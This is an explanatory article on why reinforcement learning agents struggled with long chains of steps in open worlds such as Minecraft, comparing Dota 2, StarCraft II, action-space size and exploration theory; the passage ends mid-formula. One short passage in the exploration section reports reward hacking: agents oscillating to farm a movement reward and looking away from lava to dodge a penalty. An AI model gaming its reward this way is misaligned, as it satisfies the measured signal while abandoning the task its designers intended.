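# Why reinforcement learning agents have struggled with complex goals in open simulated worlds, and how fast this may change

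## Agents, simulated worlds and the record to be explained

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Between 2015 and 2019 it produced programs that matched or beat strong human players at several Atari video games, Go, and the strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2. It did much worse in open simulated worlds. These are large virtual environments, such as the game Minecraft, where a player can go anywhere and do thousands of different things, and where a worthwhile goal may take many steps to reach. Language models, which learn mostly by predicting text, improved quickly over the same period.

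### Learning from reward, from data and from demonstrations

An agent is a system that acts in a world. At each step it receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and takes an action, such as pressing a key. The world then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action. In current systems, a neural network computes this rule. An episode is one run from a starting point to an end, such as a lost life, a finished match or an hour of play. RL adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the total reward.

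The quantity that training tries to raise is the discounted return. From step t onward it is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that comes later counts for less. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set γ to 0.997 for Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent from Google DeepMind. At that setting a reward 1,000 steps away weighs about 5% as much as an immediate one, and 1,000 steps is 50 seconds of Minecraft.

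Atari games are convenient because each has a score, so, as Irpan (2018) remarked in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, nobody has to argue about what the agent should maximise. In other environments, a researcher writes the reward by hand. A sparse reward arrives rarely, perhaps only when the agent reaches the final goal, while milestone rewards are also given for intermediate steps, such as making a first tool. Both kinds score what the agent did without showing which action would have been better, so the agent has to find that out by trial and error, which takes many attempts. Even the Atari system that Irpan singled out as sample-efficient for its time needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach the human level on the median game, whereas most people pick up an Atari game in minutes.

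Self-supervised pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, needs no reward. The model learns to predict parts of its training data, such as the next word of a text, a hidden patch of an image or the next frame of a video. The data contain the right answers, so each page of text provides many small corrections without anyone having to label it or let the model act. The result is a general-purpose model that engineers can adapt to particular tasks.

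Behaviour cloning applies the same kind of prediction to actions. Given recordings of people or expert programs playing, training adjusts the policy to assign high probability to the action the player took. It minimises −Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where aₜ is the recorded action and o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far. This avoids blind trial and error but needs recordings that include the actions, which are scarce. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) note in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that chess, Go and StarCraft are unusual in having large online archives of games with every move recorded, whereas ordinary gameplay video shows the screen but not the keys pressed. Cloning also teaches the policy to imitate the recorded play, whether good or bad, so many systems clone first and then improve the policy with RL. Below, "from scratch" means training without human demonstrations, gameplay video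 or a pretrained model.

### Minecraft and its chain of steps

Minecraft generates a new three-dimensional world of blocks for each game, with forests, deserts, oceans and caves. Players dig up blocks, turn them into tools and buildings, and fend off monsters. Fan, Wang and colleagues chose the game for *MINEDOJO*, their 2022 suite of thousands of Minecraft tasks, partly because it has no built-in reward to maximise and no fixed storyline. Researchers must therefore pick a goal, and many have picked getting a diamond because it requires a long series of earlier steps in the right order.

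A player starts with empty hands. Hitting a tree yields logs, which the player turns into planks and then into sticks and a crafting table. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe, which can break stone. With stone, the player makes a furnace and a stone pickaxe, which can break iron ore. The player smelts the ore into ingots in the furnace and uses them to make an iron pickaxe. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, and they can be mined only with an iron pickaxe or something stronger.

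The chain continues with obsidian, which forms where water meets lava and frames a portal to the Nether, a hostile second dimension. There the player has to find a fortress and kill creatures called blazes for their rods. Other creatures, Endermen, drop pearls. Rods and pearls combine into Eyes of Ender, which fly toward a buried stronghold when thrown, and twelve eyes open the portal inside it. That portal leads to the End, home of the Ender Dragon, where ten crystals keep healing the dragon until the player destroys them. Killing the dragon counts as finishing the game. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, divide the route from starting empty-handed to killing the dragon into thirteen dependent steps. A player can also lose progress by dying or by dropping something essential into lava.

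Baker and colleagues timed how long proficient players, hired as contractors, took to reach each step in the chain. The median player needed 50 seconds (970 actions) for a crafting table, 1.2 minutes (1,390 actions) for wooden tools and 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions) for stone tools. The median for a diamond pickaxe was more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 actions a second. The exact figure is unknown because fewer than half of the contractors made one in a 20-minute session. Hafner and colleagues give 20 minutes as the average time to a diamond, one step before the pickaxe. For the whole game, Faldor and colleagues quote a median of 45 hours from a website that collects playing times, and a speedrun record of under seven minutes.

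### Three interfaces to the same game

An agent can see and control Minecraft in very different ways, and the difference matters more than it may seem to.

Through the native interface, an agent plays as people do, receiving the screen image and sending keyboard and mouse actions 20 times a second. It has to do everything this way, including using menus, where it drags items into particular slots with the cursor. Menus are an obstacle for agents. Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *HiSTEVE 1.0*, built an agent that plays this way and examined its failures on menu tasks. It could open the correct menu and begin to use it, then go wrong while placing several items in turn or collecting the result.

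A simplified action set removes some of that burden. According to Baker and colleagues, earlier Minecraft work lowered the frame rate and bundled crafting and attacking into macros, single actions that each stand for a sequence. Under the native interface, collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions even when the agent already faces the tree. One macro can replace all 60, and another, such as "make planks", can replace the cursor movements needed for crafting.

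The code interface uses neither the screen nor the keys. The agent writes a short program, a software library runs it in the game, and the agent gets text back. The library is usually Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for Minecraft bots. A program can make a bot mine a block or walk to a point, with a plugin planning the route. It can also read the exact type and position of nearby blocks and creatures, including, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge, blocks behind solid rock that no human player could see.

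Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hidden knowledge helps in *EviCraft*. They ran six language models as program-writing agents in the same ten worlds with the same tools, and varied only which facts about the world the system could use. In one condition it could use only blocks that the agent had seen or touched, while in the other it could read every block in the surrounding area, including buried ones, as standard Mineflayer tools do. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs without access to the hidden blocks and in 76% to 94% with it. The strongest model reached one in 72% of runs without access, less often than any of the three weaker models with access.

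They also split the chain into stages and gave one model the prerequisites for each. On stages with nothing hidden to find, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with sight only and 149 of 150 with full information. On stages that required locating iron, diamonds, obsidian, a fortress or the final portal, it succeeded in 41 of 150 with sight only and 125 of 150 with full information. So the ready-made tools had been doing the searching, and obtaining a diamond through the code interface is weak evidence that an agent can look for one. The gap to screen-based play is probably wider still, because the sight-only agents saw in all directions at once and recognised every block without error. When Yi and colleagues narrowed one model's view to a 110-degree cone, its success rate at obtaining diamonds fell from 32% to 10%.

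An agent that fails with mouse and keyboard may have a good plan but no reliable way to carry it out. Information alone doesn't make an agent competent either. The weakest of the six models gained least from information about the hidden blocks, because it could rarely complete the steps needed to use it.

### The record in games and in language

The table sets results in games beside well-known language models of the same years. DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Nature* in 2025. That year, Shibu (2025), in *Google's AI Is Getting Really Good at Minecraft*, reported its developers' claim that it was the first to obtain diamonds from scratch. The 2019 contest in the table is MineRL, which challenged entrants to train a diamond-finding agent. According to Gizmodo's *An AI Learned to Play Minecraft, and It's Actually Pretty Good*, none of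 the 660 contestants succeeded.

| Year | Result in a game | What the developers supplied | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Atari: human level in several games (DQN) | Game score as reward; no human play | – |
| 2016 | Go: AlphaGo | Records of human games | – |
| 2018 | – | – | BERT |
| 2019 | Dota 2: OpenAI Five | Hand-shaped rewards; game data in place of the screen image | T5 |
| 2019 | StarCraft II: AlphaStar | Records of human games | – |
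| 2019 | Minecraft: no diamond in the MineRL contest | Recordings of human play | – |
| 2020 | Minecraft: diamonds in about 0.1% of attempts | Simplified actions; human demonstrations | GPT-3 |
| 2022 | Minecraft: first diamond pickaxe (Video PreTraining) | Gameplay video; milestone rewards; native interface | ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Minecraft: first diamonds from scratch (DreamerV3) | Milestone rewards; simplified actions | GPT-4 |
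| 2025 | Minecraft: first diamonds from recorded play alone (Dreamer 4) | Human play with actions; a fixed order of sub-tasks; native interface | GPT-5 |
| 2026 | Minecraft: first reported completions by language-model agents | Code interface or ready-made tools | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon |

In the bottom row, Faldor and colleagues claim only that their team of four agents was the first to complete the game autonomously with the standard Mineflayer library, in a random world and without game-specific tools written by people. Two hobby projects had already reported killing the dragon with more help, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made tools, and the other used a planner that played a fixed world chosen for speedrunning, in the game's Peaceful mode. Sportskeeda's *Minecraft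 Redditor uses bot to kill Ender Dragon* covered an older claim, about a 2022 bot whose author said it could play from start to finish. That bot was apparently a hand-written script. If so, it has no bearing on learning, but it does show that a program with enough human knowledge built in may not need to learn anything.

The puzzle is why the middle of the table took so long. Within three years of AlphaGo, learning agents had reached the top level of human play in StarCraft II, a fast game with hidden information. That same year, nobody could train an agent to dig up a diamond in Minecraft, which children do. Language models went from BERT to GPT-4 in five years, and by the end of that period the best Minecraft agents that learned by RL were getting diamonds some of the time, with substantial help.

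Saying that RL agents "struggled" is a claim about degree. Even Irpan, despite the pessimistic title of his 2018 post, wrote that he believed deep RL could work. He complained that it needed too much experience, depended on delicate reward design and often settled on poor strategies.

Success rates give the clearest measure. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes with the native interface, Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and got a diamond 0.7% of the time. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings without ever practising in the game, and screen-and-keyboard play has produced better results. Baker and colleagues let their agent practise, rewarded it for reaching milestones, and got diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes. Progress since has been slow. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported on an agent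 whose showcase achievement was making an iron pickaxe. It averaged 37.4% on a benchmark of short tasks, against 36.8% for the best earlier system they compared. On their own set of 14 longer goals, it succeeded 42.9% of the time at gathering and crafting, and 14.3% of the time at recovering from setbacks or pursuing loosely specified aims.

The skills were also narrow. The Atari results that Irpan discusses came from 57 networks, each trained separately on a single game. Fan and colleagues describe the champion Atari and Go agents as specialists that do not generalise beyond their training tasks.

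The table's third column records the help each agent received. DreamerV3 used no human gameplay but had milestone rewards and a simplified action set. Video PreTraining kept the full controls but relied on tens of thousands of hours of gameplay video. When Baker and colleagues trained a fresh network without the video, using the same controls and milestone rewards, it earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

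## Wide action spaces

One explanation for agents' poor record in open worlds is that they have too many actions to choose from at each step. The action space, the set of actions available at one step, is wide when it is very large. Width is separate from horizon, the number of steps between the start of a task and the outcome that counts. For example, a quiz with a single question and a million possible answers has a wide action space but a horizon of one step.

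A wide action space can slow learning in several ways. An agent acting at random seldom hits on the useful action among thousands. If it estimates each action's reward and picks the highest, more actions mean more chances that the highest estimate is too high by luck. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list this overestimation as a known effect of large action sets. Old experience also becomes outdated faster. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, note that in a large action space an agent's current and earlier policies are very unlikely to make the same choices for many steps in a row. Games played by the earlier version then become poor training data for the current one.

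### Counting the choices

An Atari joystick allows 18 actions. A chess player has around 35 legal moves and a Go player around 250. NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text characters, accepts roughly a hundred key commands. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes MineRL 1.0, a research version of Minecraft with the native controls, where an agent picks among more than 4,000 combinations of 20 buttons at each step while also moving the mouse continuously in two dimensions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports 8,000 to 80,000 available actions at an average step in the team battle game Dota 2, depending on the character. StarCraft II has about 10^26 choices per step, according to Vinyals and colleagues, because one command can go to any subset of a player's units.

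The size of an action space depends on how engineers define the controls. People play both Dota 2 and Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, but the figure of 8,000 to 80,000 actions for Dota 2 comes from an interface in which "attack that unit" is a single action, so the agent doesn't have to move a cursor.

With A choices at each of T steps, there are A^T possible sequences. For a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, 4,000 choices at each of 24,000 steps give 4,000^24,000, or about 10^86,000, sequences, even without counting mouse movements. The table repeats the calculation for other games. Its StarCraft row uses figures from *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), in which an average game lasts about 15,000 internal steps and the player acts on roughly one in twelve.

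| Task | Choices per step | Steps | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game | 35 | 80 | 10^124 |
| Go game | 250 | 150 | 10^360 |
| StarCraft II game | 10^26 | 1,250 | 10^32,500 |
| Dota 2 game | 8,000 to 80,000 | 20,000 | 10^78,000 to 10^98,000 |
| Minecraft, diamond pickaxe | 4,000 (mouse ignored) | 24,000 | 10^86,000 |

These totals are a bad measure of difficulty. By this count, a game of Dota 2 has about as many possible action sequences as making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, and a learning agent beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019. The Minecraft total includes every distinct sequence, but a great many have the same effect. Jumping while chopping a tree still fells the tree, pressing a key with no function in the current menu changes nothing, and turning left and then right by the same amount leaves the player facing the same way. The player can also use any nearby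 tree. A learning agent also doesn't test whole sequences one at a time, since it can get better at the early steps and build on them.

The formula does show that the number of choices (A) matters much less than the number of steps (T), because the exponent, T × log₁₀ A, is proportional to T but grows only with the logarithm of A. Cutting Minecraft's 4,000 combinations to Atari's 18 would still leave about 10^30,000 sequences, whereas keeping all 4,000 but making each choice last 100 steps would leave about 10^860.

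The log-collecting example from Baker and colleagues illustrates the same point on a small scale. They calculate that a random policy has a (1/2)^60 chance, or about one in a billion billion, of making the 60 consecutive attacks needed for one log. Even with only two options per step in that calculation, attacking or not attacking, the task is out of reach for blind trial and error.

### A hundred thousand tokens at every step

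Language models are evidence against the claim that wide action spaces are the obstacle. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, which is more options than the Dota 2 interface offers. A 1,000-token answer is one of about 10^5,000 possible strings, yet models routinely produce good answers.

They can do this because pretraining has given them a strong prior, meaning a tendency that exists before any practice on the task. After the words "the capital of France is", a trained model puts nearly all its probability on a handful of tokens. Entropy can be used to calculate the effective number of choices, or effective width. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to token i, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and the effective width is 2^H. A model that gives four tokens equal probability and the rest none has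 an entropy of 2 bits and an effective width of 4. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over the same vocabulary has an effective width of 100,000.

RL on a language model normally starts after this narrowing. The model's attempts are already mostly sensible text, so trial and error only has to sort good answers from merely plausible ones, which is much easier than finding language among random tokens. A game agent trained from scratch has no such help. Language models therefore show that a policy with a good prior can handle a wide action space, but not that an agent without one could.

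### How designers make the choice manageable

One remedy is to factor the action, splitting one large choice into several small ones. The Dota 2 agent had up to 30 kinds of action, 4 possible delays, 189 units to target and 81 nearby positions, which multiply to 1,837,080 combinations. A network with a separate set of outputs for each part needs 30 + 4 + 189 + 81 = 304 outputs. What it learns about targeting a unit with one kind of action also carries over to other kinds.

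The parts may depend on each other, however. A good target for a healing spell is a bad target for an attack, and a network that picks the spell and the target independently can mismatch them. An autoregressive policy picks the parts in order and feeds each choice into the next. *StarCraft II* is also the short title of a research paper, *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which gives the rule as

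π(a | s) = π(a⁰ | s) × π(a¹ | a⁰, s) × π(a² | a⁰, a¹, s) × …

where s is the situation, a⁰ is the kind of action, and a¹, a² and so on are its details. The agents of Mathieu and colleagues choose seven details in a fixed sequence: the kind of action, when to act next, whether to queue the order, whether to repeat it, which units should carry it out, which unit to target, and which point on the map. To select its own units, the agent picks from the list of units up to 64 times.

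A language model also writes a sentence as a series of smaller choices, one token at a time. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^25 strings, a tenth of StarCraft's 10^26 possible actions. Whether a decision counts as one very wide step or several narrower ones is partly a matter of definition, but the form of the output still affects performance. Vinyals and colleagues tested agents trained on human replays against one of StarCraft's built-in opponents, adding components one by one. A pointer network, which selects items directly from a list of any length, raised the win rate from 7% to 36%.

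Masking removes actions that the rules currently forbid. Before the agent chooses, the software sets the probability of each unavailable action to zero and rescales the rest. Berner and colleagues wrote filters that checked, for instance, whether a spell had recharged and whether a valid target stood nearby. In the matches against the champions, these filters left an average of 8.1 of the 30 possible kinds of action.

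Frame skipping reduces the number of decisions in a game but not the number of actions available at each one. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the agent acted on every fourth frame, which turned about 80,000 frames into 20,000 decisions but slowed its reactions. In StarCraft, the agent chose how long to wait before acting again, so the delay became another part of each action.

Designers can also delete actions or turn continuous controls into a few fixed steps. Kanervisto and colleagues tested such changes by training the same algorithms with different sets of controls, and the results varied by game:

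- In a toy task of moving to a goal, agents learned more slowly as the number of actions grew. Splitting the controls into separate buttons reduced the slowdown.
- Across six Atari games, restricting the agent to the buttons that each game uses made no clear difference. In the racing game Enduro, agents did better with the full set.
- In the shooter Doom, continuous mouse control prevented learning in all but the simplest scenario. Extra movement buttons, on the other hand, improved results in the harder ones.
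- In Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game, allowing the agent to walk backward slowed learning.
- In a StarCraft exercise about producing soldiers, masking was crucial, and deleting unneeded actions improved the final result substantially. In two simpler StarCraft exercises neither change helped.

These results depend on which actions are available as well as how many. Backward movement adds only one button, but an agent acting at random uses it to undo its own progress. Doom's extra buttons were useful enough to justify the effort of learning them. Deleting an action also limits what the agent can ever do, and someone has to know the game well enough to choose which actions to delete.

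Multi-step skills, like the Minecraft macros described earlier, bundle many actions into one. Researchers call such a skill an option when it has a set of situations in which it can start, its own policy, and a rule for stopping. With 50 skills of about 100 steps each, the 24,000-step route to a diamond pickaxe becomes 240 decisions, with about 10^408 possible sequences. If the skills work, this reduces the number of sequences more than limiting the keys the agent can press could.

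*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes using expert replays to find macro-actions, which are sequences of commands treated as a single action. The procedure collects command sequences from the replays, ranks them by frequency, removes duplicates and meaningless runs such as repeated camera movements, and keeps the most common ones. The knowledge of which commands belong together therefore comes from human players.

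Agents that act by writing programs take this idea furthest. Their action space is enormous because an action can be any text, but one line of code can replace hundreds of key presses. This approach suits language models, which have a strong prior over programs, but would be hopeless for a network that starts by producing random text.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are the best tests of whether RL can handle wide action spaces, because the agents that mastered them chose from at least tens of thousands of actions at every step.

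In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold to buy equipment. OpenAI Five, built by the company OpenAI, controlled a team's five heroes with five copies of one neural network of about 159 million parameters. At each step it received about 16,000 values, such as positions, health and the time until a spell recharges, rather than the image on the screen. Berner and colleagues limited these values to information that a human player could get, although the agent received all of it at once, while a person has to click around the map.

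The agent chose a kind of action and then its details, in the factored form described above. Teleporting had a separate output for its destination because it is a rare action with a strategic purpose. The designers found that the training signal from frequent combat targeting would otherwise outweigh the small signal from teleporting.

Hand-written scripts chose the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, decided which items to keep ready, and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. The team gradually handed over control to the agent, and some additions destabilised training. The agent could quickly learn never to use a new action, and so never discover the few situations in which it helped. This is perhaps the project's clearest sign that a wider action space can harm learning, and it came from adding single actions to an already large set.

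The system trained by self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against older ones. It did not learn from recordings of human play, though statistics from human games helped to vary the items heroes carried in training. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the system played 180 years of games every day, using 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. The main run lasted ten months and included 180 days of training, which at the 2018 rate would be about 32,000 years of play. The hardware grew over time to as many as 1,536 graphics processors for the learning step alone.

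Berner and colleagues estimate that the run used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a full day. They kept changing the game version and the network during those months and carried the old agent over each time. A second run, started from scratch after the changes were finished, took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days. Its agent beat the original in more than 98% of games.

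The agent earned 5 points for a victory, but it also gained points for gold, experience and damage to enemy towers, and lost points when a hero died. The designers chose these amounts using their knowledge of the game. They subtracted the opposing team's average reward so that neither side could gain from a game in which both collected more. They also scaled down late rewards, because heroes grow so powerful that these would otherwise outweigh earlier ones.

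A smaller experiment trained an agent on wins and losses alone. The agent reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0 and the team's hand-written bot scores about 105. It learned much more slowly than an agent trained with the detailed reward, and the version that beat the champions scored far higher, at 254.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, two games to none. It then played 7,257 public games over four days and won 99.4%. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, often because it was losing.

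The matches used a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of its 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. When the project became public, *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the restrictions seemed to avoid much of the strategic planning, such as choosing heroes and equipment. Later versions only partly addressed this objection, since the scripts still bought the items and a separate search program picked the heroes by comparing the agent's predicted chance of winning with each line-up.

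The public games also exposed some weaknesses. Twenty-nine teams beat the agent a total of 42 times, so some teams beat it more than once. The agent also handled the hero Earthshaker badly, because it had trouble with the geometry of a spell that puts a wall across the ground.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds bases and commands up to hundreds of units. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar, like OpenAI Five, received structured data instead of the screen image: a list of visible units with their properties and an overview map. It had to move a camera to see details, as people do, and a limit of about 22 actions every five seconds kept it from winning through inhuman speed.

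AlphaStar began with behaviour cloning on anonymised replays of human games, and after cloning alone it rated above 84% of human players. Mathieu and colleagues later used the same public source to assemble 1.4 million games by fairly strong players, totalling more than 30 years of play.

The agent then trained with RL, receiving a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues used human games in this stage too. In part of the training, the agent received extra reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. It also received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the cloned policy.

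The agents trained in a league, in which three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played against current and past members. Nine other agents, called "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days. In a smaller experiment, adding exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1,540 to 1,824.

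An early version of AlphaStar beat two top players in December 2018, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that those matches used a single map and a different interface. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) claims that the final version reached the top league of a popular esport without any restrictions on the game. Playing anonymously on the public server, it was rated above 99.8% of ranked players with each of the three races. It won 25 of 30 games with its best race and 18 of 30 with each of the others.

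Those ratings come from few games, and opponents didn't know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who could play it repeatedly and look for flaws. The public trial of OpenAI Five suggests this limitation matters.

They also measured how much the human data contributed, in a reduced set-up with one map and one pairing of races:

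| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Cloning, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the cloned policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies from human games | 1,540 |

For comparison, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" opponent scores 418. So without human data, RL produced an agent worse than the very easy opponent. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this more to the difficulty of learning long plans than to the number of available actions. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to fly them. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that would make aircraft worth building.

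The two projects show that RL can work in a wide action space. AlphaStar handled 10^26 choices per step, using human play as a prior. OpenAI Five handled up to 80,000 and learned its policy without imitating anyone, over games nearly as long as the route to a diamond pickaxe. But a wide action space may still make learning harder. In both games the designers gave the agent meaningful commands, so it never had to discover how to steer a cursor onto a target, and OpenAI Five needed thousands of years of practice. Berner and colleagues limit their hypothesis about where the method should work to two-team contests that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Minecraft has no opposing team whose skill rises with the agent's.

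### Minecraft with ten actions and with all of them

The 2019 MineRL contest suggests that the wide action space was not the main obstacle to obtaining diamonds in Minecraft. The contest's interface offered almost a million combinations of buttons and menu commands, plus the camera. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, the winning team reduced all of it to ten actions, fewer than in Atari, and the runner-up reduced it to 216. Still, no entrant obtained a diamond. The contest allowed limited practice, so the result doesn't show that ten actions could never be enough. DreamerV3's later success with simplified crafting also depended on milestone rewards and much more time in the game.

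Ryu and colleagues tried the opposite, keeping every button and supplying knowledge of the task. In their system, Mirror, a video model trained on footage of people playing generates the next frames of a successful game. A second network, which must learn the controls from scratch, predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames. It tries them with some random variation and learns from the results which actions cause which changes. It receives no rewards and no recordings of human key presses.

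After about 140 hours of play, Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 15.6%. With the same amount of practice, DreamerV3 made an iron pickaxe in 1.7% of episodes, even though it received rewards and had easier controls. Mirror's episodes were longer and continued after death, but Ryu and colleagues report that it still did much better than DreamerV3 under DreamerV3's rules. Mirror also had substantial help from a hand-written program that chose each sub-goal by checking the player's inventory.

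Mirror found no diamonds this way. When the researchers replaced the video model with an expert agent playing ahead in a copy of the game, the same learning method, using the full set of controls, reached diamonds after about 80 hours. Learning what 4,000 button combinations do is thus manageable when something else indicates what should happen next. A wide action space slows practice and can hide a rare but necessary action, as it did in Dota 2. But it can't explain why agents with ten actions failed, since their difficulty was finding the right long sequence.

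## Exploration over long chains of steps

Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown to find ones that lead to reward. An agent trained from scratch starts by acting almost at random, and it learns nothing about the goal until some run of actions happens to earn a reward. When the only reward comes at the end of a long chain of steps, that may never happen.

### Twenty decisions with ten options each

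Suppose a task consists of 20 decisions with 10 options each. Only one of the 10^20 possible sequences earns a reward, and the others earn nothing, even if just one decision is wrong. An agent guessing at random needs about 10^20 attempts on average, which would take about three million years at a million attempts a second.

If the agent also gets a milestone reward after every second correct decision, it finds the first correct pair after about 10 × 10 = 100 attempts. If it then starts each attempt by repeating the pairs it has already found, each new pair takes about 100 more attempts, so finding all ten takes about 1,000 in total. With n decisions, A options and a milestone after every m decisions, the expected number of attempts is roughly (n/m) × A^m.

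| Reward after every | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 20 decisions | 10^20 |
| 10 decisions | 2 × 10^10 |
| 5 decisions | 400,000 |
| 2 decisions | 1,000 |
| 1 decision | 200 |

The number of attempts grows exponentially with the gap between rewards (m) but only linearly with the length of the chain (n). A long chain is therefore manageable if the rewards are close together, but one wide gap can take more attempts than the rest of the chain combined. If the first ten decisions had a reward after every second decision but the last ten had only the final reward, the first half would take 500 attempts and the second half 10 billion.

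*TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on searching for the shapes a molecule can take, includes a similar calculation for a chain of T steps with two possible actions per step. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^T samples to solve the whole chain directly. If the agent first masters a chain of one step, then two, and so on, it needs about 2T³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 50 steps, that is about 250,000 samples instead of 10^15.

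The assumptions behind these calculations don't hold in real games, which sometimes helps the agent. For example, many different sequences lead to a diamond. If three of the ten options were acceptable at each of the 20 decisions, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts, which is still hopeless but far better than once in 10^20.

The assumption that the agent retains earlier stages is more fragile. If it can repeat each stage it has learned only 90% of the time, it reaches the later stages less often, and the total rises from 1,000 attempts to about 1,700. At 50% reliability, the total rises to about 102,000. Neural networks can also lose old skills while learning new ones. Each Minecraft episode takes place in a new world, so the agent has to retain a general skill, such as finding and felling a tree, rather than replay a fixed sequence of keys.

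Milestones also have to be reachable through random play. Baker and colleagues' untrained network couldn't reach even the first log. Rewards for partial progress can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues had a language model write such rewards for Minecraft agents. One agent moved back and forth to collect a reward for movement. Another, penalised whenever lava was in view, looked up or down to avoid seeing it and stopped exploring.

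### Combination locks and lower bounds

Theorists call this kind of task a combination lock. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) gives a formal version, which it traces to work by Koenig and Simmons. An episode has H steps and begins in a special state. During the first half, one action keeps the agent in that state, and any other action sends it elsewhere for good. During the second half, the agent stays where it is whatever it does. It receives a reward of 1 at the end if it is still in the special state, and 0 otherwise.

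Q-learning, the family of methods behind the 2015 Atari agent, estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each state. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent has made H/2 correct choices in a row. Until then, the estimates are equal and can't guide the agent toward the correct action.

A common way to explore is ε-greedy, in which the agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best and occasionally takes a random one. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) compares the method's regret, the reward lost relative to the best policy, in short and long tasks. In one-step tasks repeated T times, its regret grows as T^(2/3), somewhat worse than the achievable √T. In a combination lock task, its regret grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task.

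Better exploration removes the exponential growth in the experience an agent needs. An "optimistic" algorithm treats rarely tried actions as if they might bring high reward, so it keeps trying what it knows least about. In a chain-like problem of size N in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), undirected exploration takes on the order of 2^N episodes, while optimistic methods take on the order of N. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, draw the same contrast for general tasks. With A actions and H steps, Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration needs at least on the order of A^H samples in the worst case, while several methods that explore deliberately need a number polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

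Length alone is therefore not the obstacle. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that if the total reward per episode is at most 1, the number of episodes needed can grow only logarithmically with the horizon. But their bound also grows with at least the fifth power of the number of states. It is useful when a computer can list the states, but not in Minecraft, where practically every view of every world is a different state.

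A neural network copes with so many states by representing similar ones in similar ways. But Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a good representation isn't enough to avoid an exponential search.

Their hard case is a tree of decisions. Each decision has two options, each option leads to a new state, and one of the 2^(H−1) final states holds a reward of 1. The agent receives d numerical features describing each state and action, from which a simple weighted sum predicts the expected reward under any policy with an error of at most δ. Du and colleagues proved that there are tasks of this kind in which any algorithm with a 90% chance of getting within 1/2 of the best possible reward must sample at least on the order of

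min(|S|, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16))

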